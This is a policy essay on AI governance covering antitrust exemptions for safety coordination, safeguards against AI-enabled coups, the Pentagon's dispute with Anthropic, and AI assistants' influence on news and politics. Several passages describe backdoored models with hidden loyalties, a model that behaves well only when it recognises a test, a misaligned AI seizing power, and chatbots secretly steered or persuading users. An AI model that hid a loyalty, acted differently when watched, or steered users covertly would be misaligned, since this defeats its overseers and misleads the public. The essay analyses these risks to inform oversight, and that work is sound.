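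Features such as inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of competition law. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous about catastrophic risks, but a company that relied on this would risk having to pay triple damages.

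Developers can still work together by publishing safety research, working through a standards body and exchanging some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks they have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

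Fear of a lawsuit does have some effect on cooperation between AI firms. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models in 2025, and ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites a suggestion that competition law may discourage joint work on unreleased ones. The Forum's director told Congress that members had discussed how to identify distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) but not how to counter it. Days after news of the safety work, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit alleges potential harm to paying subscribers.

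Official guidance would be the simplest improvement. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them. They began asking for views on new ones in February 2026. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. One said industries had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Agencies can also revise guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute. But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

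### How to draw an exemption

Congress has solved a similar problem before. Companies were reluctant to warn competitors about cyberattacks, so the two agencies announced in April 2014 that competition law should not stop them. That did not reassure everyone, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law stating that sharing cyber-threat information for defensive purposes does not violate competition law.

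The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced in the Senate in July, copies this approach and goes further. It would protect companies that share information or help each other address certain risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI.

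Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, both find that their new models can design a dangerous pathogen, and they agree to delay releasing them for 60 days. They don't need permission, but they must first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. If a customer sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that any purpose other than addressing the risk was insubstantial. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop the delay if they can't prove this, or if the delay is likely to increase security risks overall.

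Putting the burden of proof on the companies is a strong safeguard, but the bill has several gaps. The part on sharing information expressly denies protection to price-fixing, market division and boycotts, but the part on joint delays does not. If Alder and Birch asked a cloud company to refuse service to Cedar until Cedar joined them, the main obstacle would be the vague "exclusive purpose" test. The bill sets no time limit on delays. The public would never see the notice, so customers might not learn of an agreement they could challenge. If the companies prove a proper purpose, the government can't stop the delay just because it greatly harms competition.

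The earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have sent notices to the FTC as well and let either agency seek to stop unreasonable anticompetitive acts. Congress should restore both provisions. It should also apply the ban on boycotts to joint delays, end each delay after 90 days unless the companies justify it again, and publish a summary of every notice.

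Just Security's article, whose authors contributed to the bill, gives another reason to pass it. According to the Forum's director, US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and distillation has helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. Fighting distillation together could give defenders back some of that time. It would also weaken the open-weight models that now hold down American developers' prices, and the companies asking for the exemption would benefit from that.

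Senators tried to add a narrow version of the exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the exemption has powerful opponents. Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports similar criticism from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is fair when companies want broad permission to slow down together, since the leaders could agree to a pace that suits them. It is a much less convincing reason to stop companies from sharing warnings about stolen weights or escaped models, which Congress could protect separately and soon.

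Even the law that serves as the model could expire. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that its temporary extension ends on December 11, 2026, and that banks and utilities are pressing for renewal until 2035.

A legally required delay would be a cleaner solution than exempting joint delays from competition law. Felstead points out that companies that stop work because a statute requires it are not conspiring. A compulsory waiting period like the one Amodei wants would also bind developers that refused to join a private agreement, and officials would set its length instead of the companies that stand to gain from it.

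## How can a few people be kept from using AI to take political power?

Competition law can punish a company that abuses its hold on a market, but it cannot stop a president from using AI to stay in office after losing an election. The traditional protection is that a ruler cannot arrest a parliament alone, so soldiers, police and officials can defeat a coup by refusing to join it.

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the quick vote had been possible because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders only passively.

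Refusing orders often fails to stop a leader. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the army attacked without him. A refusal works only if many people join it and replacements are scarce. Advanced AI could make replacements plentiful. A leader whose drones could clear a building and whose software could run the tax office would depend on a few technicians instead of thousands of soldiers and clerks. Armies still need soldiers, but AI agents already do a lot of office work, so officials may lose their power to refuse before soldiers do.

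### Three ways to seize power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

The crudest way to take power with AI is to build systems that openly obey one person. A president might order that military drones take commands only from his office, on the grounds that war moves too fast for the usual chain of command. Davidson and colleagues would forbid such personal loyalty and have developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, which is close to law-following AI. Inspectors could test the system with simulated orders, such as one to surround the legislature on election night. They would also have to confirm that the drones run the model they tested. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, makes this fairly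 easy because it changes if anyone alters a single weight. But a model that recognises the test may refuse the simulated order and still obey a real one.

An AI could also have a hidden loyalty to a particular person and behave normally until that person needs it. A company's chief executive, a rogue engineer or a foreign spy might train this loyalty into a model, and a model that helps to build its successor might pass it on. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed that this kind of concealment can work. The researchers trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

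Testers can't find a model's secret loyalty by guessing what triggers it. A password of ten random letters has about 140 trillion possibilities, so even a million guesses a second could take four and a half years. Looking inside the model works better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams that could study its weights and training data found the goal, and the team that could only send it messages did not. A real plotter would hide the evidence more carefully, perhaps by deleting the training data. Developers should therefore record every training run and make sure no single employee can alter the records. Auditors could also rerun short stretches of training to check whether they get nearly the same weights.

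Even if a company's newest system weren't disloyal, it could be far better than any other at hacking, military planning and persuasion, and the few people who controlled it could use it for months before outsiders learned what it could do. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent groups, tell outsiders what the systems can do, and log how their own staff use them. Auditors could check the logs against the hardware. If a company has 200,000 chips and reports that 120,000 serve customers and 70,000 do research, auditors should ask what the other 10,000 are doing. Every group with access is another target for thieves, so outsiders should use the model on the developer's computers rather than receive its weights.

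People who worry more about rogue AI than about ambitious politicians also have a reason to support these safeguards. A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to carry out the takeover and can't easily use people to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

### One AI project or several?

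Some proposals would put the most advanced AI under a single organisation. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had proposed an international consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

The case for centralising AI development is that a single project is easier to guard and has no rivals to race. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A single project with the same security would face a 10% chance, and it could afford much better security. It could also stop to deal with a safety problem without losing customers to a rival, although a national project might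 worsen the race with other countries.

The case against a single project is that whoever controlled it would have no rival with the skill to notice a hidden loyalty or the means to resist a coup. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed centralising Western development for this reason in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), though they found the question very unclear overall.

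More projects also mean more people who might try to take power. If each project's leader has a 2% chance of trying, the chance that someone tries is about 10% with five projects and 2% with one. Five projects are therefore safer only if rivals make an attempt at least five times less likely to succeed. That is plausible when the projects are a few months apart and much less plausible when one is years ahead. So the best arrangement is probably several developers of similar strength, all under the same strict security rules.

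An international project would spread control among governments, but the country hosting its computers could send soldiers to seize them. Splitting the computers among several countries, so that none could run the strongest model alone, would reduce this danger.

The worry about central control predates all these plans. In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to the licensing proposals of Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that licensing and secrecy would concentrate power, because a few people would have full use of the strongest models while everyone else would get only the products those people chose to sell. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

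Two months later, Seger and colleagues replied to arguments like Howard's in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had spread the benefits of software widely, but thought that for some future models the risks of publishing the weights would outweigh the benefits. They also thought there were other ways to share control. Davidson and colleagues' plan to share access among vetted groups is one of them. Howard's fear looks better founded now than it did in 2023, because in June 2026 the White House secretly chose which organisations could use GPT-5.6 first. But his remedy looks worse, because publishing the weights of a model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws would help criminals as much as citizens.

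### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the mass surveillance that AI makes possible.

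The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation came on March 3.

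Hegseth relied on two statutes, which different courts reviewed:

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252, on military technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Illegal | Legal, by two votes to one |

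The government argues that it can't fight with a tool whose maker may object to how it is used. Officials said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The officials doubted that the software would keep working in the next operation. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) and noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already blocked some government tasks. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

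Anthropic replies that it has no such control. The district court found it undisputed that the company can't see the military's prompts or change or shut down a model already in use. Its two limits were only contract terms, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The court concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The court noted that on March 4, a day after the designation, a senior official wrote to the company that "we are very close here".

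The appeals court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term. Anthropic trains every new version, and the majority answered the point about control by saying that the Pentagon can't use AI that remains "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority read the 2018 law as making the company's motives irrelevant.

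Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Buying from several suppliers protects the public less against a coup if the government can make all of them drop the same limits.

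The Pentagon has the better argument about who should decide. Nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, and another company might refuse to serve a government simply because it disliked the party in power. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company, and the district court said it was free to do so. Cancelling the contract would not have removed Claude from contractors' products. That is a reason to do more than cancel, but it doesn't justify banning contractors from all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

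Allowing "all lawful uses" of AI also protects people only as far as the law does. American agencies can buy some personal data from brokers without a warrant. Few officials had time to read all of it, but an AI system could use it to compile a file on every citizen. Congress is the right body to decide whether that should be legal, and it would be better for Congress to set the limits than for a company and a cabinet secretary to negotiate them in private.

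The D.C. Circuit ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain for now. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) says the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own wording shows that it had different threats in mind. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

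### Could secret release decisions favour one party or company?

A government that decides who gets a new model first can use that power to favor its allies. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. The Trump administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps one in which he or his family had invested. Because the rules are secret, outsiders might never find out.

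A month's head start would let a campaign test thousands of messages and find the weak points in its own computers or its opponent's. The advantage is small if last month's public model is nearly as good. A head start could be worth more to a company. Alder, an invented company, has revenue of about $27 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a fifth, holding it back for 30 days would cost Alder about $160 million, and some of its customers might move permanently to the favoured competitor.

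The think tank distrusts this president, but its argument applies to any president. It wants every restriction on a model, whatever legal power the government used to impose it, to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The override would need careful drafting, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of its own. It has to pass a bill and, if the president vetoes it, find a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Letting each restriction expire after a few weeks unless Congress extends it would avoid this problem, because the president would need Congress's votes to keep the restriction in place.

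### Safeguards on the state itself

The United States already has a partial version of most of these safeguards:

| Safeguard | What exists | What people propose |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative approval | Congress receives notices and reports | A vote before high-risk uses begin |
| Court review | Suppliers can challenge their exclusion | Quick review of any restriction on a model |
| Rules for access | A voluntary framework that officials have not published | Public criteria and disclosure |
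| Audits for hidden loyalties | Security tests before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model | Independent audits of weights and training records |
| Multi-party military control | A two-person rule for crews that handle nuclear weapons | Several AI suppliers, and no one person in command of too many systems |

Congress mostly learns about military AI decisions after they are made. Its defence law for 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to its policy on autonomous weapons within 30 days, and the next year's law added annual reports on which of these weapons it has approved and deployed. The policy, last revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* takes its name from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials.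 The comparison is apt because a system that does the work of ten thousand officials should get at least as much scrutiny as the head of their department.

A workable law would list a few uses of AI that need approval from Congress, such as mass surveillance of citizens, weapons that choose human targets without supervision, and software that can order arrests. Lawmakers could study secret details in closed committees, and each approval would expire after two years. Congress could enforce the rule by refusing to fund any listed system it had not approved. This check would be weaker when the president's party controls Congress, because legislators often defer to a president of their own party. Requiring 60% of the votes would usually force the governing party to win over some opponents, but it would also let a minority block a useful system, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

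Courts are better at protecting companies than citizens. Anthropic could sue because it received a letter, but people rarely know that an agency has watched them. The Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance programme in 2013 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. The EU's AI Act addresses this problem for live facial recognition in public places by generally requiring police to get advance approval from a judge or an independent authority, but it doesn't cover military or national security uses.

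Even companies that win in court may win too late. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September, about three weeks before the court ruled.

Published rules for access would make favouritism easier to spot. When a model is released to the public, if not before, the government should name the organisations that received it early. If the government offers anything to one party's campaign, it should offer the same to rival campaigns that day.

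The Pentagon says it fears that a supplier might alter its model to fail the military, which is a fear of hidden loyalty. Audits would address this fear more directly than a ban on one company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is equally true of the models from Anthropic's competitors. But the armed forces should not be the only auditor, because their leaders might want a model that is loyal to them. An office that answers to the legislature should be able to examine the same weights and records.

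Davidson and colleagues would have governments buy military systems from several independent suppliers and make sure that no one person directs enough AI to stage a coup. One way to limit any one person's control is to give five officials separate electronic keys and require any three of them to approve the use of armed AI inside the country. If each official has a 10% chance of approving an illegal order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve is about 0.9%. The rule would not slow operations abroad. It fails if the five don't decide independently, so no more than two of them should owe their jobs to the same person.

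## What if most people get their information from a few AI systems?

If most people got their news from a few AI assistants, a single mistake could mislead millions of them at once. The assistants might also be unusually persuasive, and an owner or a government could secretly make them favour one side. Requiring several officials to approve the use of armed AI does not stop anyone from influencing how people vote in this way.

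### How many people use AI for news

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and a month later Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Far fewer people use these assistants for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which drew on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that about 10% use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette reports that it isn't rising in Britain or the United States.

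Weekly use of chatbots for news rose by three percentage points in the past year, an increase of 43%. Most people would get news from chatbots every week by about 2040 if use kept rising by three points a year, or by 2031 if it kept growing by 43% a year.

These figures leave out the AI summaries that Google puts above its ordinary search results, which people see without choosing to use a chatbot. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a search produced an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time and on a link inside the summary 1% of the time. When it didn't, they clicked on an ordinary result 15% of the time. The gap may be partly because Google adds summaries to questions that are easy to answer. But publishers' click-through rates have also dropped sharply, according to Reuters' *Google must let UK publishers opt out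 of AI search* (2026).

People who use chatbots for news may be more curious. In 27 markets, 9% of respondents use them for news, and 4%, nearly half of those users, say they always or often click through to the original source. The Reuters Institute warns, though, that people don't always report their own habits accurately.

### One mistake, millions of readers

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised one of the largest checks of what AI assistants tell people about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). In 31% the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major errors of fact. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of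 its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, and developers have replaced their models several times since the broadcasters' check, so error rates could be much lower today. The broadcasters should repeat the check every year.

However, the danger of relying on a few assistants depends more on whether they make the same mistakes than on how often they are wrong. If three assistants each get 5% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong on only one question in 8,000, so when one is wrong, comparing their answers will almost always reveal a disagreement. If they all rely on the same bad source, all three could be wrong on one question in 20, and comparing them would reveal nothing. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice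 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second assistant is therefore a weaker check than a second newspaper with its own reporters.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. Models that gave facts and evidence persuaded people most. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

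In another experiment, published in *Nature* and focused on the 2024 US presidential election, Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that these shifts are larger than the average effect of political advertising. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

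Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, but the AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. People mostly could not tell the AI's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

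All these participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot that resembled the popular ones and had people use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

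| Experiment | People | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| British political issues | 76,977 | 8.3 points with a simple instruction to persuade, 10.6 with an instruction to use facts | 36 to 42% left after a month |
| Trump and Harris | Over 2,300 | 2.3 to almost 4 points | About a third left after a month |
| AI against expert persuaders | 6,923 (2,782 rated their views again later) | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for people | 1.9 points for AI after 5 to 10 months, nothing detectable for people |
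| Hidden persuasion in everyday use | 3,160 | 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, against 21 for one open conversation | Unknown |

Hidden persuasion had little effect, partly because there were few opportunities for it. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. Those who did see it changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a long argument. Users also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

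The field experiment is the best guide to what a company could secretly achieve today. Its main weakness is that the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. Even a small effect could decide a close election. If half of a state's voters used one assistant, and it moved one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by one point, which is more than the 0.9 points by which Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024. But Velez and colleagues expect the effect to be even smaller in a prominent election, because most people already have firm views.

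### Assistants can also correct false beliefs

A persuasive assistant can do good. Across nine trials cited by Velez and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect they found for an open conversation about basic income. In the best-known of these trials, from 2024, belief in a chosen conspiracy theory fell by about a fifth, and the drop lasted at least two months. An assistant can answer the exact point that troubles someone, at any hour and without losing patience. A third of people who use chatbots for news say they ask the chatbot whether a source is reliable.

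This is a strong argument against rules that would make assistants avoid politics. But chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The people who train and instruct an assistant mostly determine whether it corrects false beliefs or spreads them.

### Steering by owners and governments

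Elon Musk's company xAI has provided the clearest examples of changes to a chatbot's instructions. In February 2025 users found that its chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instructions. In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. The company blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions. In July xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and within days Grok was praising Hitler, for which the company apologised.

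People noticed these changes quickly because the results were crude. A company that wanted to influence an election would be more careful. It might have its assistant describe one candidate's plans in detail and the other's in a sentence, or refuse to argue for some positions. In late September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, so this kind of slant could appear in many more conversations than a chatbot's attempts to bring up basic income.

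Governments also influence what AI systems say. Since August 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and models such as DeepSeek's avoid questions about the 1989 massacre in Beijing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

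The American order is far milder than China's rules because it covers only what the government buys, and suppliers can show compliance partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. An agency has good reason to refuse a model that lectures its staff. But the order defines neutrality by naming an idea the president opposes. A developer may also find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate government version.

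### Publishing instructions and testing for slant

Developers write system instructions that an AI assistant reads before each conversation. A law could require large developers to publish the exact text of these instructions and every change within a day. Journalists could then see when an assistant had been given new instructions about an election, and employees would know that outsiders might read what they wrote. Such a law would have made Grok's instructions public in February 2025, when a user had to extract them.

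Publishing instructions does not reveal a slant that comes from training, and a company could publish one text and use another. After the July incident, xAI blamed outdated instructions in a separate part of its software. The duty to publish should cover every instruction that can affect an answer, and an auditor should occasionally check the published text against the one in use. Developers could withhold a few lines that would help criminals get around safeguards, as long as the auditor could still read them.

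Tests can reveal some of what published instructions don't. One method is to send an assistant paired requests, such as to write essays supporting and opposing a higher minimum wage, and compare the quality of the responses. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. Velez and colleagues recommend a second method, which is to send the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. In their experiment, the altered chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who ran 1,000 similar conversations would expect about 34 mentions. If the unaltered chatbot made only five, the change would be obvious.

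An assistant that knows its users could still choose to steer only some of them, such as undecided voters in one state, and an auditor testing it with a new account might never see this happen. Auditors would need real conversations from volunteers who live in different places and have different politics.

People disagree about what a neutral answer is. An assistant could give both sides equal space, reflect average public opinion or follow the experts. Equal space seems fair on the minimum wage but would mislead people about whether vaccines cause autism. Auditors can avoid much of this problem by reporting how answers change over time and differ between assistants, with examples, instead of giving a single neutrality score. A sudden shift in answers before an election needs an explanation even if nobody can say which version was neutral.

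### Should the government decide what counts as neutral?

In the United States, free-speech law would stop most attempts to regulate the slant of AI answers directly. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it said that a state can't interfere with private speech to achieve the ideological balance it prefers. Broadcasters have had less protection because radio frequencies are scarce, but AI assistants aren't limited in number that way. Lawyers still disagree about how far the First Amendment protects a model's output, so a law that required balanced answers would face years of litigation.

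Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court, but judges may still block them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A rule that makes companies publish the instructions they already give their AI systems is more likely to survive a challenge, because it doesn't require them to take a position on anything.

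Giving officials power over chatbots' answers is dangerous even where the constitution allows it. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because, he said, their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. He called this possible consumer deception, although such a ranking is plainly an opinion. An official with the power to fine companies for bias could make every assistant favor the government. That would be worse than bias at one company, because users couldn't escape it by switching.

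Governments should require disclosure and pay for tests, but let others judge the results. Several universities or news organisations could run the tests, and none should need a minister's approval to publish. The testers might have biases of their own, but readers could compare their results.

### Paying the publishers that assistants rely on

If AI answers take away publishers' readers and income, AI assistants will eventually have fewer reliable sources and may repeat the same mistakes more often. An assistant can't report on a council meeting, for example, if no journalist attended it.

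Britain acted first. On June 3, 2026, its competition authority, the CMA, ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. Google must also credit publishers with clear links and let them refuse the use of their content for fine-tuning models. It has until early March 2027 to comply. In its *Publisher CR final decision*, the CMA also considers AI services outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. On June 17, the CMA ordered Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features (*Google search fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026).

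Google announced an opt-out for publishers worldwide on the day of the first British order. The European Commission then asked publishers whether they would use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Opting out doesn't lower a site's ordinary ranking, but the site may disappear from the part of the page that people read first.

A publisher that opts out alone gains very little. If ten newspapers report a minister's resignation and one refuses to let Google use its article, Google can write the same summary from the other nine. Opting out gives publishers bargaining power only if most of them do it together, which competition law may treat as a boycott. Opting out could also make AI answers worse if careful newspapers leave and propaganda sites stay.

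The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content in AI answers since December 2025 and could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. On October 29, 2026, five French publishing groups added a complaint about the launch of AI answers in France that July. They say publishers depend on Google's search engine while Google uses their content in features that replace visits to their sites (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The groups released no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge the publishers' losses. The Commission had already fined Google €460 million in July over how it ranks its own services, but that decision doesn't cover AI summaries (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

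Some publishers want payment instead of an opt-out. A French press association has asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI summaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). The CMA says it may bring forward further measures to ensure a "fair exchange of value". One model is Australia's 2021 law, which lets publishers bargain together and, if talks fail, has an arbitrator choose between the two sides' final offers.

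Compulsory payment can lead companies to drop news rather than pay for it. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. Compulsory payment also favours rich companies. If a licence for a country's newspapers costs $50 million a year, Google can easily pay, but a new assistant may have to do without news. Fees should therefore depend on an assistant's revenue or use, and small developers should pay little or nothing. Some of the money should go to local reporting, since big publishers would otherwise negotiate the best deals for themselves.

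Clear links cost much less and help readers check an answer. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot users are more likely than search or social media users to click through to verify a story or learn about its source. But a link is useful only if the page supports the claim, so auditors should check a sample of links.

### Borrowing plurality rules from broadcasting

Many democracies limit how much of the media one owner can control, even if the owner has done nothing wrong. German law presumes that a broadcaster has a dominant influence on opinion if its channels attract 30% of television viewing over a year. The company can't then buy more channels, and it must reduce its holdings or take steps such as giving airtime to independent producers. Britain limits a single group's ownership of both major newspapers and commercial television, and allows foreign states only small stakes in newspapers.

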